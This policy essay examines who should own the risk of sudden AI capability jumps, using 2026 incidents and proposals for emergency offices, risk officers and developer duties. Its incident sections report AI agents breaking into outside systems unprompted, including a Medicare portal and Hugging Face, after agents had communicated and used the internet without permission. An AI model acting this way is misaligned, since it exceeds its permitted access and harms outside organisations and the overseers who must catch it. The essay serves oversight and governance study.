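The European Commission comes closest to covering the middle tasks. It can verify, decide and restrict, but only for models that reach the European market. In the United States, where the company in the example would probably be, the tasks are split among an NSA director who sets a secret threshold, a testing centre without authority, a Commerce Department with a disputed power over foreign access, and a task force that is still writing its report. None of these bodies has all the duty, authority and resources needed to manage the jump as a whole, so it remains an unowned risk.

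| Task | US federal government | California | European Union | United Kingdom | China | Between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer (voluntary) | Developer, under its own framework (binding) | Developer (binding for models on the market) | Developer (voluntary) | Developer (voluntary for dangerous skills) | None |
| Be told | NSA and testing centre (voluntary) | Emergency office (binding, but only incidents and periodic summaries) | AI Office (binding for size and incidents; model report due by release) | AISI (voluntary) | Internet regulator (binding before many public launches) | US–China channel (voluntary, incidents only) |
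| Verify | Testing centre and NSA (voluntary) | None | Commission (binding; unclear before release) | AISI (voluntary) | Internet regulator (binding, mainly content) | None |
| Decide | Developer, unless Commerce intervenes | Developer | Commission, for the European market | Developer; Cabinet committee for the government's response | Internet regulator, for public services | None |
| Restrict | Commerce (binding but disputed; foreign access only) | None | Commission (binding, European market only) | None, short of emergency regulations | Internet regulator (binding, public services only) | None |
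| Manage the consequences | Cyber agency and Treasury clearinghouse (cyber only) | Emergency office | National governments | Lead department for each sector | Officials under the national emergency plan | None |

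## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about responsibility

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times without anyone instructing them to. Each time, somebody had to notice the problem, tell the people affected and decide what to stop. The incidents were not capability jumps, but a jump would require the same work, so the incidents give some idea of how quickly companies and governments carry out these tasks.

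### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an internal OpenAI model researching public medical spending retrieved non-public files from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The information it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's later review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Nobody at OpenAI or at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the retrieval at the time.

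OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident in July. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next nine days from emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament in November. The email went to an inbox for public reports of security weaknesses, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, informed Australia's electronic intelligence agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

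It therefore took 93 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period | Who knew | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Nobody | 55 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI and, increasingly, government agencies | 9 |

If OpenAI found the breach before 12 August, the first period was shorter and the second longer. A law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the second period by about 26 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 55 days.

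Australia had no such law when the agent entered the portal, when OpenAI found out, when it sent the email, or on 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in October that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Under California's law, where it applies, incident reports go to that state's emergency office and not to a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

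Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Waiting a day or two for that reason is reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but it doesn't justify waiting 29 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the email. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent the email.

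The government also lost some time. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and a briefing for the minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. By 19 September the agency still hadn't contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute. A ministerial adviser suggested doing so because people would ask when the institute had been told. The low rating fairly reflected the damage, but security experts described the breach as the first of its kind. An agency that ranks incidents only by damage will be slow to report the first sign of a new danger.

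The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet eventually took charge of a rapid review involving five other bodies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

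A separate parliamentary inquiry told the prime minister on 12 October that the late disclosure showed the need for stronger safeguards (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Its final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. As the law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), none of them changes the law by itself, and the government doesn't plan to introduce its bill until 2027.

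OpenAI has started reporting breaches faster, though no law requires it to. Shortly before the October hearing, it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon credited new real-time monitoring of models during tests. This is good evidence that monitoring can remove most of the delay, but weaker evidence that voluntary reporting works, because OpenAI was about to face hostile questions from Australian politicians and had a strong reason to report quickly.

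### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was the first to notice that OpenAI's agents were breaking into its systems. The intrusion began on 11 July, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating after an internal security alert on 19 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its role only when it contacted Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*,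 the agents accessed a limited set of internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models.

Ten days is quick compared with the Medicare case, but OpenAI could have acted much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an internal failure. The leaders handling it did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. They fixed the immediate problem and allowed testing to resume, and the agents entered Hugging Face within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

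OpenAI had full authority over its own tests and more than enough money to stop them, but no one there had the job of connecting what two teams had seen. The problem of many hands can evidently arise inside a single company, so naming a developer as the owner of a risk doesn't settle who in the company has to be told about it.

No public body has published an investigation comparable to the companies' own. OpenAI wrote the main technical report with help from the security company CrowdStrike. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately examined the agents' behaviour. Their outside scrutiny makes the account more credible, but neither can legally require a developer to hand over evidence.

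Hugging Face also depended on AI companies for part of its response. When its staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead, and OpenAI later gave them access to its models with fewer restrictions. A government could have arranged this access in advance to help the victim of such an attack.

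In Britain, the incident led the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to ask the AI minister on 4 September which reporting requirements covered such incidents. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop unsafe development among the gaps in British safeguards.

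American lawmakers had not prepared for this kind of incident either. Hundreds of agents shared their findings and divided up the work, a clear example of the multi-agent risks that Hung and colleagues found almost absent from federal documents.

### Other breaches during tests

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, affected outsiders. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If the earliest breach happened in April, it took at least three months to become public. Anthropic later reviewed hundreds of millions of records of its models' work and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no breaches of Australian government websites.

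The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life, 2026) says Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but the Anthropic tests may have come earlier. The report is a second-hand account, so some details may be inaccurate.

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its past tests for more. The American government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, which would pay for that search for at most

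$10 million ÷ $500,000 = 20 days.

A public body therefore couldn't repeat the search on its present budget, even if OpenAI handed over all the data, but it could still collect the results. Each victim knows about its own breach, but only the developer knows about all of them, so outsiders need a central record to tell whether the breaches are becoming more serious.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

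The November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits to millions of people, was a different kind of incident. The department's systems showed signs of trouble on the night of Thursday 26 November, and it took a range of services offline as a precaution. It announced the disruption on Friday and confirmed on Saturday that a deliberate attack had caused it. *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that payments continued as normal and that the department had no evidence that personal information had leaked.

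On 30 November the prime minister told MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled the DWP cyber attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) describes this as an early assessment, made before a forensic investigation was complete. The government had not named the attacker, the AI tools or the methods, and investigators were still checking whether anyone had seen or taken data.

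The public response was far quicker than in the Medicare case, partly because it was already clear who had to respond. The department owned the systems, and the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre could help. People who missed appointments because of the attack would not lose benefits. But these arrangements dealt with the damage, and none of the three bodies could order a developer to withdraw an AI model if investigators traced the attack to it.

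The National Cyber Security Centre also found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The rise in reported attacks since September is therefore a reason to repair old systems sooner, but it isn't evidence that AI models suddenly gained a new skill.

### What the companies stopped

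The companies themselves made most of the decisions to halt AI work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ended the tests involved and deactivated the model mainly responsible, according to updates to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). It also delayed several large training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the two companies' pauses in August. The Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI in September.

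| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until it had added safeguards |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until confident in new safeguards |
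| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | Next stage of developing its latest model | Six weeks |

No government could have stopped this much work so quickly. OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, Tom Duff Gordon, told MPs that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra showed how seriously the company took safety (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). The cancellation is evidence for his claim, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell.

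But most of the pauses were short. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost a developer $500 million, so at the same rate two weeks would cost about $38 million. A company that accepts the smaller loss might not accept the larger one, particularly if its competitors carried on. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI had made the same kind of decision in early July, when it resumed testing a few days before the break-in.

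### Incidents and capability jumps

None of these incidents proves that a capability jump happened. Each is a single result with no earlier trend to compare it with, and the model might have been able to do the same thing months before if a test had given it the opportunity. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", while OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident involved state-of-the-art cyber abilities, so the incidents also differ in the level of skill involved.

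A rising number of incidents would be hard to interpret too. Suppose one test in a million leads to a break-in. A company that runs 10 million tests and detects a tenth of the break-ins will record one. If it later runs 100 million tests and detects half of the break-ins, it will record 50, even though its models are no more capable and behave no worse. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it began searching old tests, so some of the growth in known incidents during 2026 came from more thorough searching.

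The absence of a catastrophe is only mildly reassuring, because even 100 independent incidents without one would be compatible with a chance of about 3% per incident. The chance of a catastrophe from a break-in at a statistics portal is surely far lower, but that judgement rests on what the portal contained, not on the number of harmless incidents. A model with the same tendencies and much greater abilities might reach systems where a mistake would do more harm.

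The delays are more informative than the counts. In the six-week example, a company discovers a dangerous skill 42 days before it plans to release the model. In the Medicare case, 38 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and the message to the prime minister's office. At that speed, the head of government would hear about the skill four days before the release.

A real jump could be handled better than that, because developers already share models with testing bodies such as AISI and would have a specialist to call. It could also be handled worse, because a surprising test result has harmed nobody yet, whereas the Medicare breach had a victim who was entitled to an explanation. Without a victim, a company could more easily persuade itself to wait until it understood the result.

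## Proposals for assigning an owner to sudden AI capability jumps

In the six-week example, only the developer knows about its model's unexpected skill, and no public body has the duty, authority and resources to deal with it. A government could create an emergency office, put a senior official in charge, appoint a chief risk officer, name a default owner for any unassigned risk, or place the duty on developers. Most of these designs do more to inform the right person than to give that person the power to stop a model.

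### An emergency office

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose a US federal office that would prepare for AI emergencies and nothing else. One of their scenarios closely resembles a capability jump. A company's previous model made its AI research two to three times as fast, and early estimates suggest that its new one makes it ten times as fast. The safety team asks for a slower pace, but managers refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Some employees are worried and don't know whom in government to contact. (METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before is close to the start of this scenario.)

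The office would forecast dangerous abilities, write emergency plans, coordinate other agencies and alert the president. Its staff would include emergency planners, defence specialists and AI experts. The office could respond to a jump only after learning of it, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff, and auditors who work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A resident auditor might hear of a discovery within a day. With monthly interviews, the office would learn of a discovery made at a random time about 15 days later on average, leaving 27 of the 42 days before release.

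A specialist office would also help the government recognize warnings whose importance isn't obvious. A junior official might learn that a model is extremely good at AI research, but a senior official without the right background might not see why that matters to national security. Staff who had already planned for such a case would be less likely to dismiss it.

In this scenario, the government should use the first 48 hours to halt development of the model, secure it against theft, and bring AI and security experts together. But the office's proposed duties don't include a power to order the halt, so the office would have to persuade the president to find one. The proposal doesn't give a cost, but a 20-person office would cost about $7 million a year at the $342,000 per employee that a later study used for the government's AI testing centre.

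### A senior official with expert advisers

A cabinet-level official already has authority that a new office would lack. A council of specialists could tell the official what the evidence shows, and the official would decide and answer for the decision. The president's council on the year 2000 problem worked partly this way.

The closest recent proposal is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends making the government's testing centre (then called CAISI) the lead agency for AI risks. A permanent working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, would coordinate the other agencies. The group would write policy playbooks matching each danger to the legal powers available, and would report to Congress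 every three months at first. Like the government's existing Cyber Response Group, it would meet regularly rather than only in a crisis.

The Institute for Progress reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 study of automated AI research. It wants the Commerce Department, where the centre sits, to lead on the most advanced AI. The centre's staff would have a direct line to a cabinet-level or senior White House official, and some would work inside the AI companies.

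Both think tanks want much more money for the centre, whose budget is about $10 million. CNAS suggests $59.2 million a year and 100 staff, and the Institute for Progress suggests at least $84 million and 184 staff. If the centre checked 30 models a year, as in the earlier example, it would have about $2 million per model under the CNAS proposal or $2.8 million under the Institute's, instead of $333,000. Either amount would pay for a serious attempt to verify an unexpected skill.

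In the six-week example, staff inside the company could hear of the result almost immediately. The centre could then spend two weeks checking it and leave the official four weeks to act. The CNAS plan is less clear about who that official would be. The testing centre leads on AI risks, but two White House bodies lead the working group, so a disagreement between them would go to the president. Giving the lead to Commerce is simpler. Commerce also controls exports, the one binding power the government has used to restrict a model.

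In June 2026, the experts and the power to act were in the same department, but the centre's work seems to have had little influence on the export order against Anthropic. Officials can ignore excellent advisers, but if they had to record the advice and their reasons for rejecting it, Congress could at least find out.

### A chief risk officer and three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into three "lines of defence". The people who run a business activity manage its risks day to day. A separate risk office sets standards for them and checks their work. Independent auditors examine whether the whole arrangement works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a version of this structure for the UK government in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021).

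His first line is eight small units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants. One would deal with AI, and the others would cover areas such as biological security and the electricity grid. The second line is a chief risk officer, supported by an office, who could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. The third is a 13-person institute outside government that would audit the work and advise the officer.

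For a risk that no one owns, the most useful part of the proposal is the chief risk officer's power to assign responsibility. In the six-week example, AISI might tell the AI unit about the result in the morning, and the officer could name a responsible minister by the afternoon. But the officer could not give that minister any power over the developer that the government didn't already have.

Ord also wants officials to rate how vulnerable the country is to each risk, as well as how likely the risk is, by considering how quickly a disaster would develop and how good the existing defences are. This suits a capability jump because a government's lack of a tested plan is easy to see, even though nobody can estimate the jump's probability well. Evidence he takes from two Cambridge researchers suggests that relying on likelihood alone had misled British planners. Before Covid-19, the national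 risk register listed emerging infectious diseases as a risk that could cause up to 100 deaths.

The whole system would cost £8.26 million a year at 2021 prices. About half would pay for the three lines, and the rest would fund the officer's first improvements. This is very little for a system meant to manage extreme risks across the whole government, and it may be too little. A unit of six people could write and update a plan for an AI emergency, but it would depend on AISI for any technical work.

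Small units are also easy to lose when governments reorganise. Ord proposed putting the AI unit in the business department, which the government split up in 2023. The science department that took over AI policy lasted until 2026. To address this, he would make the chief risk officer largely independent of ministers. The officer would report both to the head of the civil service and to a committee chaired by the head of the outside institute, so that neither could suppress a warning unnoticed.

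### A default owner

A much simpler reform would be a rule making a named body responsible for any serious risk that nobody else has accepted. In Britain, the Cabinet Office already coordinates the response to an emergency until somebody chooses a lead department, and the rule would extend that fallback to prevention. Israel requires ministries to plan for risks outside their mandates, which has a similar purpose but spreads the work among ministries instead of giving the risk to one of them.

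If departments had two weeks to volunteer before the rule applied, a third of the six weeks could pass with nobody in charge. It would be better for the default owner to start on the first day and hand the risk over if a more suitable department came forward.

Naming a default owner is the only one of the five designs that covers dangers nobody has thought of yet, and it costs almost nothing to adopt. But without spare staff or money, the default owner would have a duty and few means of carrying it out. Departments would also have a reason to refuse awkward risks, knowing that the default owner had to take them, and it could end up with the hardest problems in government and no expertise in any of them. A small reserve budget and a published list showing how long each risk had been waiting for a permanent owner would help.

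### Duties on developers

Only the developer can stop the model on the day a capability jump is discovered, and it also has the money and engineers to respond. A law could therefore make the developer responsible for the risk, and public bodies would only need to check that it had done its job.

Such a law would have to cover test results, which most reporting rules do not. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", and that three of its four categories require actual harm. According to the Institute for Progress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require a developer to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research. This would cover one of the most worrying kinds of jump before release,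 but the unexpected cyber skill in the six-week example would be reportable only if another part of the bill covered it.

Someone must also be ready to receive the report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a government agency to coordinate emergency containment where appropriate and to have enough access to a company's models to investigate the cause.

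The law could give companies financial reasons to meet these duties. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three approaches to harm from AI agents. The first is ordinary liability, which makes a company pay for damage it causes. The second protects a company from lawsuits if it accepts outside audits and discloses what it finds. The third is a no-fault fund, which compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Only the second gives the developer in the example a direct reason to speak up before anyone is hurt, since it could lose the protection if it hid the result. The protection would also give the developer less reason to be careful, so the audits would have to be good.

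Ordinary liability is weak against the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it is worth. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, which means that victims would not have to prove carelessness. It also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that nobody can insure. Punitive damages could work by charging for the disaster in advance, through smaller cases. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the company is worth $300 billion, and the same bad practice causes 100 small accidents for every disaster. Courts could add

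$700 billion ÷ 100 = $7 billion

to the damages for each small accident, and the company would then have a reason to abandon the practice. A judge would find it very hard to justify that ratio of 100, though, and a jump that has caused no accident gives the court no case to hear.

Insurance can work earlier. If a developer must carry $10 billion of cover and the insurer sees a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, the premium must be at least $100 million. If the new test result raises the chance to 3%, the minimum premium rises to $300 million. At the earlier rate of $500 million for a six-month delay, avoiding the extra $200 million would justify spending more than two months making the model safer. This works only if the insurer hears about the result and knows how to price the risk, and insurers have no more experience of capability jumps than anyone else.

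Few laws of this kind exist to learn from. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that the European Union revised its product liability rules but never adopted a proposed directive on AI liability.

| Design | Owner | Power over the developer | Public cost per year | Likely result six weeks before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office | New federal office | None listed | About $7 million for 20 staff | President gets a warning and a plan |
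| Senior official with advisers | Cabinet-level official | The department's existing powers | $59 million to $84 million for the testing centre | Experts verify the result and the official decides |
| Chief risk officer | Minister chosen by the officer | None new | £8.26 million for all three lines and the officer's fund | A minister takes charge quickly |
| Default owner | Body named in the rule | None new | Small, plus a reserve | Work starts before departments agree who should lead |
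| Duties on developers | The developer | Full control of its own model | Cost of enforcement | Developer can stop at once but may prefer to release |

### Thresholds and emergency powers

An owner also needs to know when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. The study recommends that they agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers practise their procedures for raising an alarm, and that governments consider compulsory reporting.

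Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control only through extreme sacrifices from those in which they could not regain it at all. When control cannot be regained, the only useful preparation is to reduce beforehand what an AI system could attack. A capability jump is far easier to handle if the developer finds it before release and somebody acts on it.

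The Institute for Progress proposes agreeing on thresholds for automated AI research in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to putting existing AI to use. The think tank suggests that this could appeal both to people who think AI research can accelerate dramatically and to people who doubt it. The doubters lose little by accepting a limit they expect nobody to reach. This is a sensible way to reach agreement, but the limit has to be measurable. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

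Emergency law in the United States is less useful to an owner than its breadth suggests. Egan and colleagues explain that a president who declares a national emergency can use more than 130 powers. The one that presidents use most often applies only to threats that come largely from abroad, so it fits theft of the model by a foreign actor much better than a capability discovered in California. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry, but its main powers lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by November. An owner should find out before an emergency which powers still exist, and the playbooks are meant for this.

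According to the lawyer Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. TechRound reported a proposed amendment to British law that would let the government order data centres to shut down. Operators would have to install systems for carrying out such an order, take part in exercises, and put safeguards in place before restarting.

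This would give a British owner real but blunt authority. Shutting down a data centre could cut off a hospital that also uses it, and a British order would have no effect on a model running in California. A narrower power to suspend one company's access to its own model would do less damage but have the same geographical limit.

None of these designs creates a global owner for sudden capability jumps. Chatham House (2026) considers international coordination close to impossible under present conditions, and advises governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis that might change those conditions. That plan is reasonable for the aftermath of a disaster, but it offers little help with a jump known only inside one company.

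### What experts thought would work

For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. The experts considered 11 categories of measures that might lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and they grew more doubtful about feasibility over the rounds.

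| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Government-imposed restrictions on actors |
| | Mandatory safety standards |

This is discouraging for anyone who wants an owner with strong powers, because most designs lack restrictions and compulsory standards. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest starting with measures that don't need the federal government, and with modest improvements such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. That protection would help outsiders test a released model, but it would help less in the six-week example, where they don't yet have the model.

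The study is small enough that one person changing their mind would move a result by about four percentage points. It also took place in January and February 2025. Since then, AI agents have broken into outside companies, and the Commerce Department has in effect switched off two models for 18 days, so "government-imposed restrictions" may now look more feasible, though perhaps not more desirable given how that episode went. A new panel could reassess feasibility and desirability, and it would be more useful if it rated particular designs, with a named owner and a budget, instead of broad categories.

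Another RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, starts from the shortage of federal action. It used interviews and five tabletop exercises to identify what businesses and civil society could do under existing law. Its suggestions include managing technical risks and using markets to reward safety. For example, a large customer could refuse to buy from a developer that would not share its test results. Such customers can give a developer more reason to be careful, but none of them could take charge of a sudden capability jump.

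### One owner or several

These proposals all assume that a risk should have one owner. The political scientist Martin Landau questioned that assumption in a 1969 article. He compared overlapping agencies, which reformers tend to treat as waste, to the spare parts that engineers add deliberately. A machine with independent backups can be much more reliable than any of its parts.

The arithmetic supports him if the agencies really are independent. Suppose one public body misses a dangerous test result 20% of the time. The chance that two independent bodies both miss it is

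0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

But two bodies that depend on the same developer for information are not independent. If the developer conceals the result 10% of the time, both will miss it in those cases however skilled they are. Each body would have to miss about 11% of the results that the developer does share to reach the same overall rate of 20%, so the chance that both miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 11%.

Adding more agencies could not bring this below 10%. A second source of information, such as a protected employee or a resident auditor, would help more than a third agency reading the same company report.

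Overlap is also much less useful for decisions than for detection. One alert observer is enough to raise an alarm, but if three bodies must all approve a halt, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so in time, the chance that all three do is only 0.9³ ≈ 73%. Landau's argument for overlap is therefore best accepted for detection only. A government should want several bodies looking for a jump and one that must decide what to do about it.

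Naming an owner could make other observers less watchful. Suppose three bodies each independently notice half of all dangerous results. Together they miss 12.5% (0.5³). If the government then appoints a fourth body as owner, which notices 85%, and the other three stop looking, the share missed rises to 15%. If they continue as before, it falls to about 2%. The appointment should therefore preserve everyone else's duty to watch and report.

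A single owner is also easier to capture, meaning that the companies it oversees come to shape its judgement. The American testing centre would face this risk under either think tank's plan. Egan and colleagues say that its success depends on good relations with developers, because the companies share information voluntarily. The highest salary in its 2025 evaluation budget was $164,000, while a comparable job at OpenAI paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares, so an ambitious evaluator might want a job at the company whose model they are testing. The Institute for Progress's plan would also place staff inside companies and let the centre sign research contracts with those companies.

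It would be better to have the owner's experts work inside each company, rotate them, require a waiting period before they can take a job there, and have someone else audit their conclusions. Keeping them out of the companies would avoid capture but leave the owner ignorant, which is worse. In Britain, Ord's outside institute would do the auditing. CNAS proposes an American review board with full-time members and the power to demand evidence after an incident. An earlier board for cyber incidents could not demand evidence, and it completed only three major investigations before the government dismissed its members in early 2025. It did publicly blame Microsoft's avoidable errors for a Chinese intrusion into government email, which an official who relied on Microsoft's cooperation might have hesitated to do.

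A government could also abuse emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Even an honest owner would make many mistakes. Suppose developers build 30 new models a year, one in 100 is too dangerous to release, and a test catches four-fifths of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The owner would halt about 0.24 dangerous models and 1.5 safe ones a year, so about six of every seven halts would be mistaken. If each halt lasted six months and cost $500 million, the mistaken halts would cost about $740 million a year. At the same rate, two-week halts would reduce that to about $57 million.

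That is a good reason to make the power short and renewable, with stronger evidence needed for each extension. A short halt is also less useful to a minister who wants to damage a company. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends that decision-makers define beforehand their emergency powers, the conditions for using them, and the evidence they will publish. It would allow secrecy only for a specific risk and subject to later review. The British data-centre proposal includes advance notice where possible and a right to challenge an order in the High Court. These limits don't remove the danger of abuse. But improvised powers have fewer limits, and a government without a defined power may improvise one, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

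### What exercises and audits would have to show

Governments could test all five designs in tabletop exercises before relying on them. The US cyber agency held two such exercises on AI security incidents, in June and September 2024. The June exercise included officials from the FBI and the National Security Agency and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Egan and colleagues, the two exercises led directly to a guide on sharing information about such incidents. An exercise on a capability jump would need to start earlier, with a surprising test result rather than an attack.

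To test an emergency office, a company employee could report an invented result to its hotline without warning the staff. The office would pass if the president's advisers heard about the result within 48 hours and somebody could name the official who would halt the model and the law that would authorize it. If the office delivered an excellent briefing but could not name the law, it would need more authority.

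A test for a senior official should include a disagreement between advisers. In the scenario, the official is travelling when technical advisers say the capability jump is real and commercial advisers say a competitor is three weeks behind. Observers would check whether someone decides on time and records the reasons, and whether a deputy can act. The test would show little if the organisers had told the official which answer they wanted.

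An audit would test a chief risk officer better than a drill. Auditors could pick ten risks at random and check whether each has a minister, a budget and a plan that someone has practised. Ten successes would be encouraging but not conclusive. If a quarter of all risks had no proper owner, a sample of ten would still miss them all about 6% of the time. The auditors should also ask for a case where a department changed its plans because the officer insisted. If there isn't one, the officer probably lacks the seniority that Ord considers essential.

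The organisers could test a default owner by inventing a danger that fits no department and seeing whether anyone starts work on it the same day. A year later, an audit should check how many real risks the default owner still holds and whether it has spent any money on them.

Developers would be the hardest to test, because they control most of the evidence. An auditor with access to internal records could list every test result that exceeded the company's own threshold, then trace how long each took to reach the board, the insurer and the government. The auditor could also ask the company to show that it can suspend internal use of a model within an hour. A record with no delayed releases could mean that the company built only safe models or that it ignored its warnings. The auditor should also read minor incident reports, because the July break-in at Hugging Face followed a series of warnings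 that OpenAI's staff had recorded but not connected.
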